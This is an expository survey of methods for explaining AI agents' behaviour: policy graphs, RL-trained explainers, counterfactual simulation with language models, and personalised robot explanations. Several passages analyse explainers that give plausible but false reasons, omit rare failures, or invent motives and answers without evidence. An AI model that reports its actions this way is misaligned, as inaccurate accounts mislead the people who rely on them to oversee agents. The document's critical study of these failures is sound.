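A policy graph keeps the frequencies that a written summary throws away. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, build theirs from a log of states and actions, without access to the agent's internals. A person first chooses a set of simple descriptions, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty", and every situation that fits the same descriptions becomes one state. The program then counts how often each action and each next state follow:

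P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor on the right is how often the agent chooses action a in state s. The second is how often that action leads to state s′, which depends on the environment.

Next, a person guesses what the agent might want. Each such guess, or desire d, consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil the desire there. The agent's intention I_d(s) is the probability that, starting from s, it will reach one of those states and take that action:

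I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum runs over all paths from s to a state in S_d, except those that have already fulfilled the desire on the way.

Take a robot vacuum with a full bin and three possible states. It is on the floor, at its base, or stuck under the sofa, which ends the run. Suppose the log shows the following for the times it was on the floor:

| Action | Chance of action | Next state | Chance of next state | Product |
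|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | 0.8 | Base | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Go home | 0.8 | Stuck | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Keep cleaning | 0.2 | Floor | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Keep cleaning | 0.2 | Stuck | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Let the desire be to empty the bin, which the vacuum fulfils by docking at the base. It always docks when it gets there, so its intention at the base is 1, and under the sofa it is 0. On the floor, it is

I(floor) = 0.72 × 1 + 0.10 × I(floor), so I(floor) = 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.8

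The program gets the same result by working backwards from the base and adding smaller and smaller contributions (0.72 + 0.072 + 0.0072 and so on) until they are negligible.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use these values to answer three questions. The answer to "What do you intend to do?" is every desire whose intention exceeds a threshold, which they usually set at 0.5. The answer to "How do you plan to do it?" is the path through the states with the highest intention. The answer to "Why would you take this action?" is the expected change in intention from the action. For the vacuum, going home raises the intention by 0.1 on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.8), and continuing to clean lowers it by 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.8). Emptying the bin is therefore a reason for going home but not for cleaning.

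Fixed algorithms and sentence templates produce all of these answers, without a language model. A language model could translate an owner's question into one of the three queries and put the result into ordinary prose. It would then be reporting numbers rather than having to find a pattern itself. But the prose would have to make clear how large an effect is. In a cooking game, the graph-based explanation for an action was that it furthered the delivery of soup, because it had a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. Writing only "it did that to deliver the soup" would hide how little the action mattered.

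### Purposes that nobody listed

If we add recharging, which also happens at the base, as a second desire, it gets the same values, 0.8 on the floor and an increase of 0.1 for going home. The graph would then support "it went to recharge" as strongly as the true explanation. An intention in this sense is the probability of an outcome, so it can't distinguish the agent's goal from a side effect. A finer graph could distinguish them only if full bins and low batteries didn't always coincide in the log.

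*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) points out that a high intention value is also ambiguous in another way. It may mean that the agent chooses its actions to reach the goal, or merely that the goal is easy to reach. A second vacuum that always heads home when its bin is full, but gets stuck one time in five, would also have an intention of 0.8, even though the first vacuum sometimes neglects its bin. Montese proposes comparing the intention with the highest value the agent could achieve by choosing its actions well. That maximum is 0.9 for the first vacuum and 0.8 for the second, so only the first falls short of its maximum.

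The list of desires matters even more. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. They wrote definitions for desires such as keeping to a lane or letting a pedestrian cross. They could attribute at least one intention to the vehicle 75.7 percent of the time. When they attributed an intention, they could expect the vehicle to fulfil it with 92.0 percent certainty.

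In one scene, another car cut in without signalling and the vehicle braked. The graph's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The list of desires did not include avoiding a collision. A careful reader would see from the 0.008 that something was missing, as Montese and colleagues did. A language model that shortened the explanation to "it braked in order to change lanes" would have removed the only warning. Montese's 2026 paper uses the same scene to illustrate the method and suggests that it might produce the explanation that the vehicle stopped to avoid a collision, but someone would first have to add that desire.

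Some of the desires also have names that imply more than their definitions justify. For example, the vehicle fulfils "ignore stop sign" whenever it is moving near a stop sign, with no relevant traffic light, and doesn't brake or stop. A vehicle whose cameras had missed the sign would also fulfil this desire, and the graph would show an intention to ignore a sign the vehicle never detected.

An agent can reliably fulfil the intentions attributed to it without having a purpose. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also built graphs of a cooking agent that acts at random, and it reliably fulfilled its attributed intentions. It did so only in states where random moves soon complete the task anyway, and in one kitchen it spent less than 0.1 percent of its time in those states. Anyone using these graphs therefore needs to know both how often the graph attributes an intention and how often the agent fulfils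 it.

### Training the explainer on readers' guesses

SySLLM relies on a model's general ability to summarise. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to explain decisions, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The explainer sees the context of a decision, such as the preceding states and actions in a game, but not the decision itself. Otherwise, it could earn its reward by repeating the decision rather than writing reasoning that leads a reader to it.

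During training, the readers are three smaller language models. Each one gets the context and the explanation, then estimates how likely every possible decision is. The explainer's reward depends on the estimate for the decision the agent actually made. Yang and colleagues also calculate a reward for each sentence. If the sentence "the bin is full" raises a reader's estimate that the vacuum will go home from 50 percent to 90 percent, the reward for that sentence is 0.4.

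Because these readers are imperfect substitutes for people, Yang and colleagues don't use their ratings directly. They train a further model by flow matching, a technique better known from image generators. It learns to turn random noise z₀ into a set of ratings z₁ like those a reader would give. During training, it sees a point part of the way between them, zₜ = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀, where t runs from 0 to 1, and has to predict the direction from noise to ratings. Its loss is

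‖(z₁ − z₀) − v(t, zₜ | context, explanation)‖²

where v is the predicted direction. Afterwards, it can start from fresh noise and follow those directions to a new set of ratings. Different starting points give different ratings, much as different people would, and the average rating of the true decision becomes the reward.

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this step. Suppose there are n possible decisions, and each reader's ratings equal a person's ratings plus random noise of size σᵣ. Using the ratings directly leaves an error of √n · σᵣ. If the flow model starts from noise of size σ, its error is at most about √n · |σ − σᵣ|, plus any error in fitting the ratings. With four options, σᵣ = 0.8 and σ = 1, the error falls from 1.6 to at most about 0.4, plus the fitting error. With σᵣ = 0.5, both formulas give 1.0, so the guarantee is no better than using the ratings directly.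 The argument also assumes that the readers' errors are random. If all three readers' ratings are biased toward sensible behavior, the flow model will probably learn that bias too.

To test the explanations, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o read them and infer the decision. SMAC consists of battles in the game StarCraft, MMLU of exam questions and MathQA of word problems. The last column shows what happened when they deleted any explicit statement of the decision from the explanation:

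| Task | Flow-based reward | Readers' ratings used directly | Best competing method | Flow-based, decision deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 76.4% | 64.0% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| MMLU | 77.2% | 70.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| MathQA | 80.4% | 69.4% | 76.3% | 76.8% |

The flow-based reward helped on every task, and the small drop in the last column suggests that the explanations didn't just contain the answer. In a test on MathQA, 45 people inferred the right decision from these explanations 89 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent with explanations from the better of two competing methods. Each person saw only three samples.

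On MMLU and MathQA, however, the decision to recover appears to be the correct answer to the question. Those scores mostly measure how well the explainer solves problems and presents solutions, since there is no separate agent whose reasons it could get wrong. SMAC is closer to explaining an agent, and almost a quarter of the explanations there failed to lead GPT-4o to the agent's decision. The explainer never sees that decision, so someone who asks why a unit retreated could receive an argument for attacking. Yang and colleagues also compare their explainer only with other explainers, so we can't tell how much of the 76 percent GPT-4o could have gotten right without an explanation.

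### The right prediction for the wrong reason

Suppose the explainer writes about our vacuum, "The battery is down to 35 percent, and the base is only a metre away." A reader might well raise their estimate of the chance that it goes home from 50 to 90 percent. This explanation then gets the same reward of 0.4 as "the bin is full", although the battery had nothing to do with the decision. The reward measures whether a reader predicts the right action, and a false reason can also help a reader do that.

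The best reply to this objection is that the explainer has to succeed on many decisions. If it always cited the battery, readers would wrongly expect the vacuum to go home when the battery was fairly low and the bin was empty, and the reward would fall. So training does favour explanations that track the agent's behaviour, at least where the data includes cases in which the possible reasons would lead to different actions.

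But the explainer could learn to predict from the bin when the vacuum will go home, and still write that the battery was the reason. The reward doesn't connect the reason in the text to whatever the explainer used to predict the action, let alone to what the agent used. The readers also reward reasons that make sense to them. If a vacuum goes home when it reaches a dark rug, an explanation about the battery would get a higher reward than the true one, so training would push the explainer towards the false explanation.

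Rewarding explanations for how well they help someone predict the agent's decisions in changed states would catch some of this, because the battery explanation leads to the wrong prediction once the battery is charged. Yang and colleagues' reward covers only the decision in the original state.

### What a few sentences leave out

A summary of fifty episodes has to leave out almost everything in them, and it can easily omit failures. Admoni and colleagues print three points from SySLLM's summary of an agent that finds a key and unlocks a door. The points describe the agent as heading for the nearest key or door and finishing efficiently, with "near-maximal cumulative rewards". In 500 test episodes, the agent failed 7 percent of the time and averaged a reward of 0.73. At that rate, fifty episodes should contain three or four failures, but none of the three points mentions one.

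Rarer events may never reach the language model. If a vacuum falls down the stairs in one run out of 500, the chance that a sample of fifty runs includes a fall is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10 percent. With five runs, it is 1 percent. Even if the sample includes a fall, the final summary may not. The captioner must have a phrase for stairs, the summary of that batch has to mention the fall, and the summary of the summaries has to keep a detail that appeared in only one of them. If only one candidate summary mentions the fall, that candidate is probably far from the average, and SySLLM picks one close to the average. These omissions follow from the method's aim of capturing recurring patterns.

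A highlight video might be better than text for showing rare failures, because its algorithm looks for important moments and, in the user study, searched 300 runs for them. Participants preferred the text, but nobody asked them about rare failures, so their preference doesn't show which format an inspector should use.

Policy graphs can lose rare behaviour earlier, when somebody decides which situations count as the same state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent at a traffic light that is green only 5 percent of the time. The agent always goes left on yellow and always goes up on green, which is the only move that earns a reward. A graph that treats yellow and green as one state shows an agent that goes left about nine times in ten, so the rewarded move looks like an occasional lapse. Yet this graph scores better than one that keeps green separate (0.71 against 0.89,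 where lower is better) on a standard measure of how uncertain the agent's next action is. The measure weights states by how often they occur, so green has little effect on the score.

The driving data include a case of this kind. The vehicle showed an intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0 percent of the time. If the graph had never attributed that intention, the share of behaviour with an attributed intention would have fallen from 75.7 percent by at most one percentage point. A written summary might well leave pedestrians out, but a user can query the graph about them and will find that in 16.4 percent of these cases the vehicle didn't slow down or stop. The graph records only whether a pedestrian was in front of the vehicle, so somebody has to go back to the original scenes to find out whether the vehicle steered around the person, the person was in another lane,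 or the vehicle simply kept going.

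## Running counterfactual simulations before explaining

A recording of a driving scene might show that the vehicle steered around a pedestrian, but not that it steered because of the pedestrian. If a parked van was also in the lane, the recording would look the same whichever of the two the vehicle was avoiding. Rerunning the scene in a simulator without the pedestrian would help identify the cause. If the vehicle still steers, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for it to do so, and the van is the more likely cause.

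For a single agent, it may be enough to edit one state and look at the next action, as Kim, Mun and colleagues do in Crafter. In traffic, the simulation has to keep running, because a change to one car alters what the others do.

### Why one rerun may not be enough

The simplest test is to take away a suspected cause and see whether the action still happens. This fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the robot vacuum goes home with a full bin and its battery at 12 percent. It would still go home if we only emptied the bin or only charged the battery, so neither seems to matter. The test also picks out causes that nobody would mention. A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but people say the lightning caused it.

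Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed an account of how people choose, now called the counterfactual effect size model. People imagine many ways the situation could have gone and pick the factor that makes the most difference across them. Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, give the procedure for a possible cause C and an effect E:

1. Simulate many versions of the situation, with likelier versions appearing more often.
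2. Give each version a twin, in which C gets a new random value and the other possible causes stay the same.
3. Where C differs between the twins, divide the change in E by the change in C, and average the results.

The average is then standardised:

causal strength = average(ΔE ÷ ΔC) × (σ_C ÷ σ_E)

Here σ_C and σ_E are the standard deviations of C and E across the simulations. This measure differs from a correlation because it involves setting C to a new value. Thunder and lightning occur together, but changing the thunder doesn't change the lightning, so thunder scores 0 as a cause of lightning.

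For the vacuum, suppose the bin is full 40 percent of the time and the battery is low 10 percent of the time, independently. Changing the bin's state changes the outcome unless the battery is low, and changing the battery's state changes it unless the bin is full.

| Possible cause | Average change | σ_C | σ_E | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bin | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Low battery | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

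The model therefore predicts that people will say the vacuum went home because its bin was full, even though neither single rerun changed the outcome. When an outcome needs both causes, the preference reverses. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) uses a game in which a player wins by drawing both a green ball (a 10 percent chance) and a blue one (40 percent). The same formula gives 0.61 for green and 0.25 for blue, so the rarer event counts as the cause. In Quillien and Lucas's own version of the theory, people also favour alternatives close to what actually happened.

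There is decent evidence that people think roughly like this. Quillien and Barlev asked 207 Americans how much winning each state caused Joe Biden to win the 2020 presidential election, and effect sizes from tens of thousands of simulated elections predicted their answers well. But the theory isn't settled. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which a rival model did as well as the leading ones, and all of them had failures.

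Quillien and Lucas restrict the theory to which cause people single out once they know how a situation works. This is the more important limitation for an explainer, which first has to use the simulator to find out what the agent's action depends on. Choosing among the real causes as a person would then makes the explanation easier to accept, but no more faithful.

### A car changes lanes

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) bases a system called AXIS on this model. AXIS has a language model run experiments in a simulator before answering a question. The language model picks a few changes, reads what happened and decides what mattered, instead of calculating causal strength.

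In one of the driving scenarios, vehicle 0 is in the right lane of a two-lane road with a junction ahead. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes to turn right, vehicle 2 waits at the junction, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. A user asks, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"

AXIS first retrieves the context, a record of the vehicles that vehicle 0 could observe, and turns it into text. It groups the raw steering and acceleration values into named manoeuvres such as "stop" or "change left", which language models handle better than long lists of numbers. The model can then make four kinds of request:

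- `what` looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.
- `remove` reruns the scene without a vehicle.
- `whatif` forces a vehicle to carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a given time.
- `add` puts in a new vehicle with a starting point and a destination.

After each request, AXIS converts the resulting movements and rewards into text, and the model writes an interim explanation. This continues for up to ten rounds, or until the model replies that it needs no more information, which on average it did after about five. It then writes a final answer from the whole history. Gyevnár and colleagues illustrate the process with these four rounds:

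| Request | Result | Interim conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `what(1, 40)` | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| `remove(1)` | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| `what(2, 60)` | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

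The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change blocked its path and slowed it down.

The second round provides the main causal evidence, since vehicle 0 doesn't change lanes when vehicle 1 is absent. But `remove` takes away vehicle 1's merging and braking together, so the result doesn't show which of them vehicle 0 reacted to. A better test would keep vehicle 1 on the road but force it to stay in the left lane. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models in the evaluation, reported a test of this kind, in which vehicle 0 carried on smoothly without changing lanes. The fourth conclusion goes beyond its evidence, because the request only returned what vehicle 2 was doing, and a waiting car can still influence the cars around it. Testing for that would require `remove(2)`.

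Even so, the simulations can correct a mistaken explanation. Without them, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had "moved ahead, creating space", when it had got in the way. With AXIS, the same model wrote that vehicle 0 was avoiding a conflict with vehicle 1 and keeping up its speed.

### What the judge scored

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five of the scenarios involve ordinary driving, two involve a vehicle that behaves irrationally, and three have a vehicle hidden from view. They compared AXIS with the same language models explaining the record without a simulator. For the prediction tests, they also compared it with no explanation. Five models wrote the explanations, though the paper lists one of them as o1 in the text and o4-mini in the tables.

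Another language model, Claude 3.5, did all the scoring. It rated how satisfying each explanation was, and it rated correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing the explanation with the researchers' description of the scenario. It also read the scenario and the explanation and predicted vehicle 0's destination and next manoeuvre, with four options for each. These predictions could be checked against the simulated drive. Nobody reran the simulator to check the claims in a finished explanation, which is a separate technique called claim-by-claim verification.

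An appendix to an earlier version, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), lists 22 user questions, so the reported accuracies convert into whole numbers of correct predictions. It also gives results averaged over all rounds:

| Model | Correctness without simulator | AXIS, best round | AXIS, all rounds | Destinations right (of 22) | Next actions right (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
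| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

(The all-rounds column weights each scenario by its number of questions. The arrows run from the model without a simulator to AXIS's best round.)

The paper reports that AXIS raised perceived correctness by at least 7.7 percent for every model, though its table shows a slightly smaller gain for DeepSeek-R1. These figures come from each explanation's best round, chosen by the same judge's ratings. AXIS therefore had several attempts at each question, while the model without a simulator had one. A real user has no judge to pick the best attempt. Averaged over all rounds, the gain disappears for Llama and DeepSeek-R1 but remains for the other three models. That average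 is a little unfair to AXIS because it includes explanations written after only one or two requests.

Accuracy in predicting destinations, which the paper calls goals, improved by at least 23 percent in relative terms for four of the models. For GPT-4.1, this improvement comes from three more correct answers out of 22. Across all five models, the judge named the right destination 65 percent of the time with AXIS, 52 percent with explanations written without a simulator, and 56 percent with no explanation. Explanations written without a simulator therefore did not help, and AXIS helped modestly.

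Predictions of the next action were comparable. All of the improvement came from Llama. The other four models together fell from 52 correct answers to 49. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mention so many causes that they confuse the judge.

The correctness ratings also depend on the researchers' descriptions of the scenarios. In the first scenario, vehicle 0 moves to the right lane, but the description printed for the judge has it moving left. A judge that trusted the description could give a correct explanation a lower rating. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is a biased substitute for human readers and call for a study with people.

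### Asking about a water tank controller

AXIS lets the language model choose the experiment, while *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mostly leaves that choice to the user. The agent in *TalkToAgent* controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and must keep the lower two at set levels. An engineer can ask about the agent in ordinary language, and a language model called the coordinator picks the right tool for the question.

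One tool estimates how much each input contributed to the chosen pump voltages. Another breaks the agent's expected rewards into parts, such as keeping each tank at its target, and shows when they should arrive. The remaining tools simulate what would happen if the engineer fixed the voltages for a while, asked for a different style of control, or described a new rule for the pumps. A second model, the explainer, puts the results into words. Three more models write code when a question needs it, check the result and help correct errors.

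Asking for a different style requires a translation from words into numbers. For "more conservative", the system smooths the agent's original commands:

new voltageₜ = new voltageₜ₋₁ + α × (original voltageₜ − new voltageₜ₋₁)

If α is 0.3 and the agent raises the voltage from 2 to 6, the smoothed commands are 3.2, 4.04, 4.63 and so on. Smoothing the commands this way is a reasonable reading of "conservative", but a controller trained to be cautious might act quite differently.

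Choosing the tool was easier than the rest of the task. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5 percent of the time when its prompt included examples, or about two mistakes per run. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, chose correctly 85.0 percent of the time without examples. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle.

Writing code for a new rule was harder. Kim, Chen and colleagues ran ten such requests seven times each, allowing up to ten attempts each time. Adding a model that advised on errors reduced the number of attempts needed and the number of failures. Some of the code ran but did the wrong thing, for example by not setting a pump to its maximum when the water was low. A language model also had to catch those cases, so the accuracy of the failure counts depends on how well it did so.

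Kim, Chen and colleagues assess the explanations only through examples, so none of these figures is an error rate for them. One example shows why the routing score isn't enough. When a target level changes, the water in a tank sometimes moves the wrong way at first. An engineer asks why the agent doesn't do the opposite for 200 seconds to limit this in tank 1. According to the paper's main text, the simulation showed that this helped tank 1 at first but worsened the same problem in tank 2 and control overall. The full answer printed in the supplement says only that the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilises both tanks. The system chose the right tool and correctly advised against the idea, but left out the initial benefit to tank 1, which the engineer had asked about.

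### A good action and its cause

All three of *TalkToAgent*'s simulation tools change what the agent does and show the consequences. The request in AXIS that forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane does the same. These simulations can show that the agent's action was better than an alternative, but not that the agent chose it for that reason.

Suppose we force the vacuum to keep cleaning with a full bin, and it leaves dust all over the floor. This shows that going home was better, but not that the vacuum went home because its bin was full. We would get the same result from a vacuum that had learned to go home whenever it crossed a dark rug, if it crossed one just as its bin filled up. To tell these explanations apart, we have to change the vacuum's situation, by emptying the bin or taking away the rug, and let its policy choose what to do. `remove(1)` is a test of this kind.

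The distinction matters less for an agent that plans by comparing outcomes, as some of the simulated cars do. If a planner rejects a route because it takes longer, the longer time is part of how it decided. But a trained network may have learned an action from its consequences during training without evaluating them when it acts. In that case, "it changed lanes to save time" might describe why training favoured the action rather than what triggered it.

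### When the simulator is wrong

AXIS's main assumption is that it has a simulator that approximates how the vehicles move and react. The original drives in the evaluation were also simulated, so the results don't show how AXIS performs when the simulator matches the real world poorly. On a real road, the drivers behind vehicle 1 would also behave differently without it, and the simulator has to predict how. If the simulated drivers are too aggressive, vehicle 0 might still change lanes to avoid one of them, and AXIS would then conclude that vehicle 1 hadn't mattered.

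Chance can mislead in the same way. The vacuum in the policy-graph example heads home only 80 percent of the time when its bin is full. If we move a chair in another room, which has no effect on the vacuum, and rerun the simulation once, there is a 20 percent chance that the vacuum keeps cleaning. It would then look as if the chair's original position had caused the trip home. With five reruns, the chance that it keeps cleaning every time falls to 0.03 percent. AXIS runs one simulation per request, which is enough only if the agents behave predictably.

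A useful control would be to rerun the original scene unchanged. If vehicle 0 doesn't change lanes in that run, we can't learn much from the simulator about why it did so on the road. Even if the rerun matches, the simulator could still be wrong about the changed scenes, which may involve situations where nobody has compared it with reality.

Mistakes in the other tools also carry over into the explanations. Kim, Chen and colleagues found an error in their program for estimating each input's contribution. Fixing it slightly changed both the results and the explanation. They say their main conclusions still hold, but a reader of the first explanation could not have told that anything was wrong.

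### The alternatives nobody tried

With about five requests per question, a model has to guess early which changes are worth trying. In the scenarios with an irrational driver, the models assumed that everyone would drive sensibly and never tried forcing a vehicle to do otherwise. The simulator therefore couldn't correct the assumption, and the explanations mostly ignored the irrational behaviour. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' baselines for the search-and-rescue game, GPT-4 assumed that the agents were rescuing.

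Hidden vehicles caused more trouble. In one scenario, vehicle 0 stops at a junction because a car on the main road has stopped, which suggests that something is coming from behind a building. Removing the visible car might well show that vehicle 0 was reacting to it. To find out how that car's stop was related to a hidden vehicle, the model would have to use `add` to put one behind the building or `whatif` to keep the car moving. Although the prompt warned that some vehicles might be hidden, the models either missed this kind of cause or treated all the other vehicles as hidden.

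More rounds don't always help. In the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a vehicle it hadn't tested before and then base its explanation only on that result. Its scores fell, then mostly recovered in the next round. Gyevnár and colleagues also attribute DeepSeek-V3's low correctness to its failure to use `remove` and `whatif`, but it also had the lowest score without a simulator, and it gained more from AXIS than most of the models did. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well choose better experiments. A simpler safeguard would be a fixed rule. In a scene with five vehicles, AXIS could remove each of the other four in turn before the model chose its own experiments.

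*TalkToAgent* mostly leaves the choice to the user, which has the opposite drawback. An engineer who suspects pump 1 will ask about pump 1 and may never learn that the cause was elsewhere.

### Saying more than the runs show

Even a well-chosen simulation covers only one situation. Kim, Chen and colleagues report an answer to a question about holding both pumps at fixed voltages for 200 seconds, or ten control steps. The run went badly, and according to the answer, the agent's actions "are superior for maintaining stability and setpoint tracking in this multivariable system". But the simulation showed only that these two voltages did worse than the agent during one change of target. Other fixed voltages might have done well, and the agent might do badly at other times.

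Explanations from AXIS can also go too far by giving a motive that the evidence doesn't establish. Several models produced explanations in which vehicle 0 wanted to avoid a "potential conflict". The example reward data in the 2025 version includes values for jolting, steering, curvature and time to the destination, but not for distance to another car. The models may have inferred the danger from the vehicles' positions, or they may have supplied the reason a careful driver would give. In the simulation without vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, which is consistent with either avoiding a conflict or improving the listed reward values.

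Readers could judge such claims better if they saw the runs. AXIS prompts the model to leave out the raw data and describe causal relationships, so a user can't easily tell a tested claim from a guess. *TalkToAgent* shows its plots next to the text, so the engineer who asked about tank 1 could look at the water level in the first few seconds and see what the answer had left out.

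## Fitting the explanation to the situation and the listener

A plot of water levels helps an engineer who knows what the curve should look like. A nurse who finds a robot stopped in a corridor needs a sentence or two, probably different from what the robot's developer would want. A language model can easily write an explanation for each of them from the same facts, but it may change the facts along with the wording.

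### What the explainer can take into account

Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum comes home and asks, "Why did it stop again?" An explainer could use five kinds of context:

- the vacuum's recent events, such as the full bin and the trip to the base
- the surroundings, such as the half-cleaned kitchen
- the question, which asks for a reason rather than a time or a place
- the dialogue so far, which may show which earlier stop "again" refers to
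- what the owner already knows, such as that the vacuum has a bin at all

The events and surroundings determine which explanations are true, and the question determines which of them are relevant. The dialogue can clarify the question, but otherwise it and the owner's knowledge should affect only how much the explainer says and in what words. An explainer makes a mistake when it treats what the owner has heard before as evidence of what the vacuum did this time.

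People also ask about much more than reasons. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. Only 9.8 percent were why-questions, while 21.4 percent were requests for details of what the robot had done. Each person asked about both videos and short written reports of robots at work. Requests for details made up 36 percent of the questions about the reports but only 16 percent of those about the videos, which already showed the details.

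Newcomers to robotics asked for such details 23.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for more experienced people, who asked more about how the robot makes decisions and would handle problems. The experienced group had only 24 members, so these differences are rough estimates. Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a language model without the relevant logs may make up its answer, even when the answer suits the listener.

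### A memory of what the user knows

In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) built a system that shortens explanations for users who already know part of the answer. After each explanation, a language model lists what the user has learned from it, in statements such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". The system stores each statement for that user, with the date and an embedding, a vector that represents the statement's meaning. A new statement replaces an old one if the two are similar enough.

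When the user asks another question, the system searches the list for statements whose similarity to a search text exceeds a threshold. It then estimates the probability P that the user still remembers each one:

P = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the system last updated the statement, and λ sets how quickly the user forgets. If λ were 0.01 per day, P would be 0.93 after a week and 0.74 after a month. The system expresses this in words in the prompt, for example by stating that the user "very likely" knows the statement from a conversation a few days ago. It also adds one of four instructions about length, ranging from a complete explanation to a single sentence.

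Gebellí and colleagues compare three architectures, which differ mainly in the search text:

- The question architecture searches with the user's question.
- The robot-context architecture searches with a short account of the relevant events and their causes, taken from the robot's logs.
- The explanation architecture has a model write a full explanation first and searches with that. If the search finds anything, a second model rewrites the explanation for the user. Otherwise, the user gets the full version.

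A question is a poor search query because it doesn't contain the answer. For example, a robot may have failed to pick up an apple because it couldn't reach the apple or hadn't seen it, and the user may know about only one of these problems.

The tests used simulated users of two robots. One patrols a hospital unit and alerts nurses to problems such as a fallen patient, and the other hands over and sorts objects in a kitchen. Each simulated user asked about two topics, then returned after a week or a month with a question about one of them or about something new. A good system would shorten the explanation of a familiar topic and leave a new one alone. These are the average reductions in length over 140 runs per case, with GPT-4o mini and a similarity threshold of 0.45:

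| Search text | Familiar topic, 1 week | New topic, 1 week | Familiar topic, 1 month | New topic, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 35% | 32% | 29% | 25% |
| Robot context | 46% | 26% | 40% | 21% |
| First explanation | 39% | 3% | 26% | 4% |

The explanation architecture did best. After a week, 94 percent of the statements it retrieved for familiar topics were relevant, compared with 83 percent for the robot context architecture and 73 percent for the question architecture. It still found only half of the relevant statements. The question architecture shortened explanations of new topics almost as much as familiar ones, so its users lost detail even on subjects they didn't know.

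Writing an explanation first has less of an advantage if the robot-context architecture uses a stricter threshold of 0.55. After a week, the explanation architecture was still clearly better. After a month, the stricter version did about as well, shortening answers on familiar topics by 25 percent and on new ones by 4 percent, and it needs only one model to write the answer.

All of these figures measure length, so they don't show whether a text that is 39 percent shorter has lost a description the user had heard before or has lost the cause. Gebellí and colleagues read a tenth of the explanations (about 600, judging by the number of runs) and found that they were truthful and addressed the root cause. They had expected this, because they gave the model a robot context that contained only the root causes and relevant circumstances, which left little chance of picking the wrong cause. A working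 robot's log contains many events, and finding the cause among them is often the hard part.

*Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, an earlier version by Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues, did use two months of logs from a hospital robot. In its examples, a model wrote a profile of each user. A simulated user who had been active all week got a short answer, while one who had been away for over a month got a detailed answer that referred to earlier conversations. But the paper presents only examples, and neither version has been tested with people, so we don't know whether users understand the shorter explanations.

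### A smart home explains its actions

*Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems* (Peña-Cáceres, 2025) uses a wider range of context. Its smart home follows rules that link an event and a condition to an action, such as turning on the air conditioning when the temperature rises by more than five degrees. When a rule triggers an action, a predictive model determines whether the user needs an explanation, when to give it and how much attention it should require. The model also selects the contents, such as what happened, why, and how to respond.

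A prompt template combines these choices with the rule, the state of the appliances, conditions in and around the house, and signs of who is at home. It also includes the user's age, technical experience and record of failing to respond correctly. The completed prompt goes to a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on most of a set of 228 scenarios. A language model drafted the explanations for these scenarios, and experts corrected them.

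The five printed examples show the kind of adaptation one would expect, but the event changes whenever the user does, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the user's profile. Maria, who is 65 and has little technical knowledge, reads that the heating is off because of a problem with the thermostat, which she needs to reset. A 23-year-old with advanced knowledge reads about a different fault. His sprinkler is off because the pressure exceeded 50 PSI, and he should adjust a valve until the pressure drops below that.

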